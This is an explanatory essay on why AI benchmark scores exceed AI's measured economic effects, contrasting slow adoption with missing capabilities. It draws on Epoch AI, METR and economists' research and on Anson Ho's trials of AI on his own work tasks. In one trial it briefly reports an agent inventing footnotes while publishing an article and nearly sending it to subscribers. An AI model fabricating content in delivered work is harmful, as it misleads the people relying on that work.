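# Epoch AI researchers on why AI's benchmark scores outrun its economic effects: slow adoption or missing capabilities

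## The gap between AI's test scores and its economic effects, and two explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now match or beat human experts on many tests, but economists still struggle to find their effect in national figures for output per hour of work. One of the two main explanations is *diffusion lag*, the delay between a technology being able to do something useful and its wide, effective use. On this view, AI is already good enough, but firms and workers have yet to catch up. The other explanation is *missing capabilities*, meaning things a job requires that current AI cannot do, or cannot do reliably enough, even for a willing user. If lag explains the gap, large economic effects are on the way even if AI stops improving now, but if capabilities are missing, those effects have to wait for better AI.

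Some of the most detailed arguments about this gap come from current and former researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that began in 2021 as a volunteer effort to gather data on AI development. It now also runs surveys and builds models of the economy. Many of the arguments appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter of short, opinionated essays. The essays give the views of individual researchers and are "not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole", so they don't represent a single Epoch position.

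Anson Ho, one of those people, still writes for the newsletter. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch and in April 2025 founded a company, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu, who also used to be at Epoch, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Mechanize says on its website that it builds "RL environments" and sells them to the leading AI labs. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated work situation in which a model attempts a task, such as debugging an application, and receives a grade that is used to train it. The company's long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. Erdil and Barnett therefore have a financial stake in the question, because Mechanize has something to sell only if today's models lack job skills that training can supply.

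### Wide use, small measured effects

AI scores highly on exam questions, research mathematics and, in tests such as GDPval, samples of professional work. Its use has also spread widely. In July 2026, Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,106 employed US adults about ten common office tasks, from maintaining records to designing software. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling addresses, which makes it less likely that only AI enthusiasts were surveyed.

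Most of this use is partial. Among workers who design software, 57% use AI for the task, but only 10% hand over all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% hand over that much. Workers report saving time in 37% of cases where AI does part of a task and 53% of cases where it does most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before. These time comparisons are workers' own impressions, which can exceed measured gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived.

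Adoption looks more limited when measured by firm. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used US Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large firms use it more. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

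AI can raise economic output in two separate ways. Companies' spending on data centres adds to demand immediately, whether or not the data centres prove useful. People may also use AI to produce more per hour, which is the effect in dispute.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate the effect of building data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), but GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. The difference is almost entirely due to imports, since most of the money goes on equipment from abroad. Including the stock market boom that came with the building raises the effect to about 0.6%. Furman left any gains from using AI out of the simulation. He wrote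 that there are signs of them "if you squint", but that they are "debatable and not large".

The signs he means are in productivity. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed them in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If that difference lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up 7% higher. But the acceleration began while AI investment was still tiny, so AI was probably not its only initial cause. Syverson also found that productivity growth picked up more in sectors that adopted AI more, though the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) similarly found that a few industries account for most of the gain and that AI adoption explains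 little of it. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity small so far.

Some economists see a larger effect. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the productivity take-off had finally become visible, after official statisticians cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Fewer workers for the same output means more output per worker, but the revision doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

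Output per hour is also a crude measure, because it rises whenever workers get more equipment. Economists therefore look at *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. If a bakery buys a second oven and its two bakers turn out more loaves, output per baker rises, but the oven accounts for the gain. If the same bakers bake more with the same oven because they found a better order of work, TFP rises. Experts disagree about whether TFP is rising or falling. Syverson writes that the pickup since 2022 holds for TFP as well. In *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, Feng Difan (2026) reports that Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling on 2026 data. If AI were already transforming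 ordinary work, economists should find it easier to agree on whether TFP is rising.

### What the statistics miss

Perhaps AI is already affecting the economy and the statistics miss it. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), by a team at Epoch AI that included Ho, describes one such gap. Nvidia designs AI chips in the United States, but contractors make them abroad, and Nvidia sells them abroad to firms that build them into servers. In the paper's example, Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 for a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre owner then pays $50,000 for the chip as part of a finished server. Nvidia's design work accounts for $30,000 of that price.

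GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Government statisticians record the $50,000 of spending and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add a $30,000 export for Nvidia's share, but they record none, because the chip crosses no US border on its way to the server maker and no foreign buyer pays separately for the design. The American contribution is therefore counted as zero. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, confirmed this account. The authors estimate that this omission has lowered measured US growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points, a lot when growth in the latest quarter was 1.5%. If Nvidia keeps growing at its present pace, the error could approach two points a year by the end of 2028.

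Epoch's 0.3 points are part of a single year's growth, whereas Furman's 0.3% is an addition to the level of GDP. The two figures are related because Epoch argues that part of what Furman counts as imported is American work. Neither figure measures productivity in the offices and hospitals that use AI. The money missing from the statistics is what Nvidia earns from designing and selling chips, so the correction would not change how a law firm appears in them, whether AI doubles the firm's output or adds nothing.

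Another measurement error concerns the firms that use AI. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call its effect the productivity J-curve. A firm that pays its staff to redesign procedures around AI is investing, as it would be if it paid them to construct a building, but standard accounts record only the cost. Official figures therefore understate productivity at first. Later they overstate it, because the new procedures help produce output but aren't counted as an input. Syverson notes that with earlier technologies the understatement could last well beyond a decade. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with real gains today and would still be in 2032, so the J-curve is hard to use as evidence for anything yet.

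### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this case its best-known form in an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not remove the limits on the later stages. They expect slow economic effects even if capabilities improve quickly, and say that a disappointing new model should not persuade anyone to adopt their view.

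They compare AI to the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the factory around it. They also argue that AI rarely takes over the parts of a job that cause delays. Earlier software has already sped up the parts AI takes over, while the delays persist because of regulation and other outside constraints. In law and science, competition can also cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit write faster, for example, both may write more.

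Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that having access to AI doesn't mean using it. Almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Usage has changed since that 2025 figure, but Furman made a similar point about firms in July 2026. He told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had learned how to get large gains from AI, that most had not yet used it at scale, and that some had become temporarily less productive because they were paying people to experiment. He said firms were using only a small part of what existing models could do. Medical AI systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

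The position in *AI as Normal Technology* mixes the two explanations more than its reputation suggests. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan listed a gap between capability and reliability among the things that slow AI down, and remarked that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A tool too unreliable for legal work is missing a capability, even if it scores well on the bar exam.

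### The case for missing capabilities

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, made the opposite case most bluntly, calling diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". Patel is a podcaster and an investor in Mechanize. Hiring people is slow and risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, yet firms do it all the time. Patel argues that an AI with a person's abilities would be far easier to take on, because it could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Patel adds a comparison from the writer Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants find their place in a new economy quickly, so if AI has not, it must lack something they have.

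Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist had told him about looking at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answers that a separate training run for every such judgement in every laboratory would be too expensive, and that people are valuable because they pick these things up from experience and a few words of correction. Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), list more gaps in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*. They write that current models are unreliable, handle long contexts poorly, struggle to act on their own and to work with images and sound, and cannot carry out long plans without going off course.

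The hiring comparison doesn't account for barriers to work other than a lack of ability. Immigrant doctors, for example, often spend years requalifying before they may practise, but that doesn't mean they can't treat patients. The comparison is also weaker evidence than Patel wants, because it shows only that AI was not yet a worker firms could simply slot in. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still argue that firms waste most of what the existing tools can do.

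### How to tell them apart

The two explanations lead to different predictions about people who want to use AI and face few barriers. These people should already show large gains if the cause is diffusion lag, but if the cause is missing capabilities, they should run into the same limits as everyone else.

Bottlenecks complicate the test, because even an eager user gains little if AI speeds up half of a job and the other half takes as long as before. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. In a restaurant kitchen, chopping is a poor substitute for cooking, so a machine that chops instantly helps little once every burner is in use. The elasticity there is below 1, which means the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

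This limit can be tight. If A is the amount of work AI does, H is the amount people do, the two have equal weight, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the standard formula for output is 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H). Starting from A = H = 1, ten times as much AI work raises output by about 82%, and an unlimited amount only doubles it.

Which explanation a bottleneck of this kind supports depends on why people still do the other half. A capability is missing if no model can do it, but the cause is diffusion lag if a model could do it and the law requires a human signature or the IT department won't grant access. Firms report both kinds of problem. Among US firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, the main barriers included immature technology and untrained workers, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

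Software designers use AI more than any other group in the Epoch and Ipsos survey, so reluctance is less likely to hold them back, but only one in ten hands over the whole task. That somewhat supports the missing-capabilities explanation. But many of them presumably work inside companies, where they have to take account of colleagues, security rules and old code. A clearer test would be someone who has the best models, has a reason to automate the work and doesn't need permission.

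## What Anson Ho found when he compared AI test scores with real work

Anson Ho studies AI for a living, thinks he uses it more than 99% of people do, and was free to hand parts of his own job over to it. In February 2026 he tried this with three tasks, and none of the results was good enough to use. Nine months earlier, he had written about a more general puzzle in an essay, *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.) When he wrote it, AI systems could already do test tasks that take a person an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less time.

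### What a one-hour time horizon measures

The hour came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do most of its tasks, times them, and runs an AI agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes to do them. The AI usually works several times faster than a person.

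In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ho accepts the trend but doesn't accept the popular interpretation that AI can do most things a person can do in an hour.

Ho had argued in an earlier essay that the gap between benchmarks and the economy arose because researchers hadn't expected AI to become useful so soon, so they built tests as cheap, simple stand-ins for real work. His 2025 argument also applies to better tests. METR's tasks are nearly all about software, a 50% success rate is too low for most work, and real tasks are hard to separate from the rest of a job.

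The horizon METR measures depends heavily on the kind of task it tests. Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that if METR had used chess, the same method would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. Ho noted that in 2025 the best AI scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes each. People complete about 73% of them. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's longer tasks were mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train for, and that only 14 of them were in the range that mattered. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

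### The price of reliability

Because few employers would accept work that fails half the time, Ho asked how the one-hour horizon changes if the AI has to succeed more often. At 80% success, the horizon in METR's data fell to about 15 minutes. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the horizon fell to about a quarter as the odds quadrupled. If the same relation holds at other success rates, the horizon at success rate *p* is 60 minutes × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

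| Success rate | Odds of success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 3 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 36 seconds |

Ho calls this a naive extrapolation, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The curve also has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) warned that improving on hard tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. A comment on the post *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 50% and 80% figures, which used to rise together, had diverged. Suppose a newer model has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Ho's method would then implausibly give it a 99% horizon of about 11 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for the older model.

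The argument still supports a drop, but its size is unknown. METR's human testers also failed often, completing only about half of the one-hour tasks they tried. Ho replies that many of them gave up out of boredom, lacked the expertise, or hurried on to tasks that paid better.

A model with a 50% success rate overall can also be reliable on particular tasks. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could rely on it for the first group once they learned which tasks those were. Learning that takes time, so some of the apparent unreliability is due to slow adoption.

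### Why AI doesn't answer Ho's email

*Task bundling* means that tasks in a real job depend on each other and on shared context, which makes it hard to hand over just one. Ho illustrated this by going through emails he had received and noting what made each hard to automate. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know his schedule and whether the job interested him. Another followed up on a project conversation that the AI had not heard. Giving feedback on someone's work required expertise in its subject, and advising people about work like Epoch's required knowing what that work is like and how Epoch operates.

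Only the request for feedback clearly requires a more capable AI. In most of the other cases, the AI hasn't been given the information it needs, and a better model wouldn't know what Ho said in a meeting either. Ho says that supplying this information would involve equipment to record conversations, safeguards for privacy and security, and new norms about having much of one's day recorded. These changes are very close to the last stage of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, in which organisations and laws adapt to the technology. Ho also writes that context is an important reason why automation has historically required firms to reorganise their work, so his best example of an AI limitation is largely an example of slow diffusion.

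But a human assistant doesn't need an office full of microphones. A good one asks questions, remembers the answers and knows after a few months which jobs the boss would consider. If AI could do the same, much of the reorganisation would be unnecessary. On this view, AI is missing the ability to learn on the job, as Patel argues, and there is some direct evidence for this. In Epoch's EBR-bench, AI systems play a long strategy board game repeatedly. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, reported in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that by August 2026 the systems had shown little if any improvement with practice.

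Length matters much less when a task does come with everything the AI needs. MirrorCode, a test by Epoch and METR, asks AI to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The AI gets the documentation and can compare its version with the original any number of times. In a May 2026 Epoch AI podcast with Ho and Burnham, Tom Adamczewski, who developed the test, said AI had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed that an experienced engineer working without AI would need several weeks. An email takes only minutes to write, but nobody can specify it that completely.

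Ho doubted that people's underuse of AI was the main cause of the gap. His evidence, which he called weak, was a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of those, 58% said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used" in their work. Only 14% said they didn't understand how to use the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them.

The most common answer combines three reasons. "Not helpful" suggests that AI lacks a capability, "not used" suggests that the employer hasn't adopted it, and "not required" could fit either explanation. The question also leaves out the other 73%, who may be using AI for much less than it can do. People who have never used AI at work can't easily judge whether it would help. Ho cites a quiz in which people predicted which tasks GPT-4 could do, and the median participant scored worse than someone who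 gave every task a 50% chance.

### Three tasks from Ho's own job

By early 2026 AI had matched human experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, but its economic effects were still small. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho attributed the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. They want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a clear end. He suggested giving up some rigour and trying AI on work people actually do. He took three tasks done at Epoch, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it, and forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try.

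Ho first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. The agent had the GATE paper, the original page and a description of the graphs. It produced a working site that looked good, but many of the numbers were wrong. For example, it showed annual world economic growth starting at 5–6%, falling to 3% as automation increased and then rising again. The site also lacked features, such as a mode for comparing scenarios.

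Ho next asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article that he had already written himself, about how well people had forecast AI progress. Its draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and gave an unsupported explanation of why forecasters had gone wrong. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. Claude added graphs, but with text in the wrong places, and so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have started again.

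The last task was to publish a finished article by copying it from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled to copy and paste, and at one point began reading the document screenshot by screenshot. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. Its cursor also briefly hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

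| Task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE web page | 10% | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article | 10% | mid-2028 |

These failures are better evidence of missing capabilities than the emails are. Ho supplied the paper, the data and the comments, and the AI still got numbers wrong and made up footnotes. The publishing task is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how Epoch arranges its work. The website's articles are text files in a code repository, which is where coding agents do best. If Epoch's staff wrote their drafts there, that half of the copying might largely disappear. Ho also says he could have done much more to get good results and that some programmers get far more out of the same tools, so an hour of one researcher's time doesn't establish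 what the models could do at their best.

Ho also does not expect to lose his job once AI can do all three tasks, because other parts of the job will become the bottleneck. For instance, if Claude could write better questions for Epoch's podcast, he would contribute by asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects AI to do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, and to take over the job a few years after that.

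### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Ho's deadline is a few weeks away, and he doesn't appear to have repeated the tests. Epoch AI lists ten pieces by him from April to October 2026, and none of them returns to the three tasks.

The trend behind his web page forecast has moved faster than he expected. When he made the forecast, the best horizon was about six hours, and he assumed it would double twice a year, which would bring it to about 24 hours by December. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had made the same median forecast in January. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

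METR's old tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, so in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with tasks that take people far longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon, meaning the length of task AI can finish, is doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst found that the doubling time barely depends on how one treats the human completion times, but that errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That could turn a working week into two days or more than two weeks.

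Ho guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days to rebuild the web page. By METR's measure, a task of that length is now roughly within AI's reach, so his 10% estimate looks too low. But the difficult part is getting an unstable simulation to produce the right numbers, which takes more trial and error than a typical test task.

Writing an article depends more on judgement, and the evidence on tasks of that kind supports Ho's caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

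For the publishing task, Ho cited METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, though they grow at about the same rate. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour headline horizon corresponds to between 24 minutes and an hour of computer use, and AI would still have a less than even chance of completing the two-hour publishing task. In August, Burnham still described fast, reliable computer use as a future development, and guessed that it would bring the next rise in adoption.

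### Tests built from paid work

Ho's comparison covers only three tasks, all personal to him. *Economic-value benchmarks*, which are tests built from paid or professional work, cover many more people's jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 480, in banking, consulting and law | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual |
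| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | only what is needed | much more than is needed | only what is needed |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The scores measure different things. On GDPval, experts preferred the AI's work to a professional's or called it a tie in 74% of cases. Judges for the Remote Labor Index decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, while on APEX-Agents a language model checks the answers against a list of required facts.

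In all three, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. One GDPval task is to write a price quote for a medical equipment customer, using a supplied request and price list. A real account manager might first have to find out what the customer needs and remember that a colleague promised a discount last year. A high score shows that AI can write the quote, but not that it can do the account manager's job. Brand and Burnham compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time writing code and more time delegating and checking it.

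Poor test set-ups have the opposite effect, making models look less capable than they are. For the Remote Labor Index, AI agents had to produce design files and 3D models on a Linux computer that couldn't run Photoshop, at first with a one-hour limit on projects that take people 29 hours on average. APEX-Agents gave models 79 tools to manage, many of which only wrapped ordinary programming tools that the models probably knew better. But the set-up can't fully explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the Remote Labor Index team extended the time limit and installed more software. In the May podcast, Burnham called GDPval close to saturated but said that models were "not even so close" on the Remote Labor Index.

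Burnham and Adamczewski disagreed about what to conclude from such gaps. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 how well AI would do on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy. He suspects that something about long, messy work makes it hard to turn into a test. Burnham thinks people expected more from the tests than they were built to show. He also argued, in support of the diffusion-lag explanation, that if progress had stopped at GPT-4, released in 2023, people would still have needed time to put a great deal of AI's economic value to use.

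OpenAI's own researchers are a better test case than Ho. They have the best models, every reason to use them, and colleagues who can connect them to the company's systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the researchers' agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. On this evidence, the agents' 50% horizon is no more than a few hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. Slow adoption can hardly explain so large a gap, because the researchers had already given these tasks to the agents.

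The blog essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls this kind of gap a "messiness tax" and suggests that it may cut the horizon by a constant factor without slowing its growth. OpenAI's figures are roughly consistent with that. If odds and horizons change in proportion, as Ho's rule assumes, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the horizon for 80% success instead. OpenAI's internal figure for that horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If Naam is right, the length of tasks AI can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length of tasks it can complete dependably, and people are unlikely to stop checking its work until it is dependable.

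## Erdil and Barnett on which work AI will automate and where its value lies

AI can now finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week, but it may still fail to copy an article from one website to another. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tried to explain this unevenness and work out which jobs AI would take over first. *Moravec's paradox*, described by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec in 1988, is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they did not match people at picking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

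### Why old skills are hard to copy

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and nobody is very good at it yet. Erdil found this incomplete because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His explanation starts with the size of the genome.

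The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, so storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. (Erdil wrote 400, but with either number the brain would need more than 100,000 times as much space.) The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections. It can specify a general design and a way of learning, but experience has to determine the rest. Evolution is then more like deciding how to build and train an AI model than like training one.

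Erdil estimates that a human brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ calculations by age 30. The leading AI models of 2024 used at least as many in training and learned from far more data, so if people still do better at something, their brains must have a better algorithm for it. Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for tasks that natural selection had a long time to work on, and where being better made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because speaking well is of little use to an animal whose companions can't understand it. Human reasoning evolved too recently to meet the first. AI can also make up for a worse algorithm with more data, which helps to explain why fluent chatbots arrived before capable robots.

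Erdil uses differences between people as a rough clue, one of several, to which skills AI will learn early. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. He argues that heavy selection for a trait leaves people much alike in it, and that we then mistake a skill for an easy one because everybody has it. So if the best people at a skill are far ahead of the median person with the same amount of training, AI will probably learn that skill relatively early.

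### Erdil's predictions two years later

Erdil expected AI to first take over software engineering, writing, composing, digital art, and the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. He also expected it to help with large parts of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because their work takes dexterity. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this later group because their jobs, though done in person, don't require complex movement.

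The predictions for mathematics and software have held up. AI now scores highly on research mathematics, and software designers hand over more of their work to it than any other group in the Epoch and Ipsos survey. Many programmers were already using AI when Erdil wrote, though, so the software prediction wasn't bold.

Management is a better test of the theory. Erdil thought the gap between the best and typical managers was even wider than the gap between the best and typical programmers, so by that signal alone AI should have automated management before software, but software came first. Erdil had allowed for this by warning that there was little data on management and that companies would want people in charge. The amount of data available seems to have predicted the order better than the gap between the best and typical workers.

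The survey covered only office tasks, so we can't draw conclusions from it about trades such as plumbing. Erdil's view implies that driving would be automated late, because it depends heavily on perception and most adults can learn it. But driverless cars are already on the road and are much safer than human drivers, according to Arvind Narayanan in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). They did need more than 15 years of testing on public roads.

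Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would sample from all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and machines. Many are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers tend to ignore these and talk about the tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the paradox look true. The objection is weaker against Erdil's argument than against the popular saying, because he was ranking jobs that people can do and machines had not yet taken over. But nobody has tested his ranking either, and his evidence on differences between people is mostly anecdotal.

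Narayanan also offers a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on evolution. AI reasons well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and a program can check millions of moves. In law, nobody can give quick, accurate feedback on millions of arguments, and a good argument also depends on common sense. This explains the early progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work, and the slower progress in management. It gives less reason to think manual jobs are safe from automation. Vision was once a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until deep learning improved it dramatically around 2012.

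### How much growth comes from research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected AI to add more to the economy through *broad automation*, the use of AI to do ordinary work across the whole economy, than through research and development (R&D) alone. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all singled out scientific research as the work that would matter most to the economy once AI could do it. Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies that office agents would be more profitable than models with the reasoning of a Nobel laureate. A month later, they helped found Mechanize.

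Erdil and Barnett began with past growth in US output per hour, which averaged about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 points of that to R&D paid for by private firms. Governments pay for only about a quarter of R&D, but the benefits of their R&D spread more widely, so Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D account for about 20% of the growth. Additional equipment and buildings per worker explain about half, and much of the rest comes from things like better management and learning by doing.

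Erdil and Barnett think these figures may undercount spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to others, but doubt that this changes the result. Even if R&D caused all 0.8 points of annual growth in total factor productivity, its share would be 42%.

The 20% estimate looks low because the calculation counts equipment as a separate source of growth, which is debatable. In the standard textbook model, firms keep adding equipment per worker in the long run only because technology keeps improving. If labour receives 60% of income, each point of productivity growth in that model eventually adds about 1.7 points to growth in output per hour. R&D's 0.4 points of productivity growth would then add about 0.67 points, or 35% of all growth in output per hour. If R&D caused all productivity growth, its share would be 70%.

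This problem has less effect on Erdil and Barnett's comparison with labour. In the US, 1% more labour of every kind raises output by about 0.6%. They estimate that 1% more R&D raises it by about a fifth as much, or 0.12%. Even if they assume that R&D causes all productivity growth, the figure is 0.3%, half that for labour. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. And since a company keeps only part of the benefit of its research, it has more reason to use AI for work that customers pay for directly.

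A second reply is that past shares are a poor guide to what would happen if AI multiplied research effort a hundredfold. On Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.12, that would raise output by about 74%, the same as having 2.5 times as much labour of every kind. With the higher figure of 0.3, the effect would equal that of having ten times as much labour. Economists estimated these figures from much smaller changes, so they are unreliable for one this large, but they show that the disagreement depends on which figure is right. Research could matter more if AI learns to do it long before it can do most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to do only R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they don't expect AI to develop in that order.

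To explain why, they went through 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists. They judged that six, including writing articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They also had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results. They argue that by the time AI can do a scientist's whole job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

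Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Erdil and Barnett decided that teaching medical students takes only abstract reasoning but that planning a study takes more. Medical science is also a convenient example, because so much of it happens in a laboratory. AI research, by contrast, is mostly *remote work*, which can be done entirely from home on a computer.

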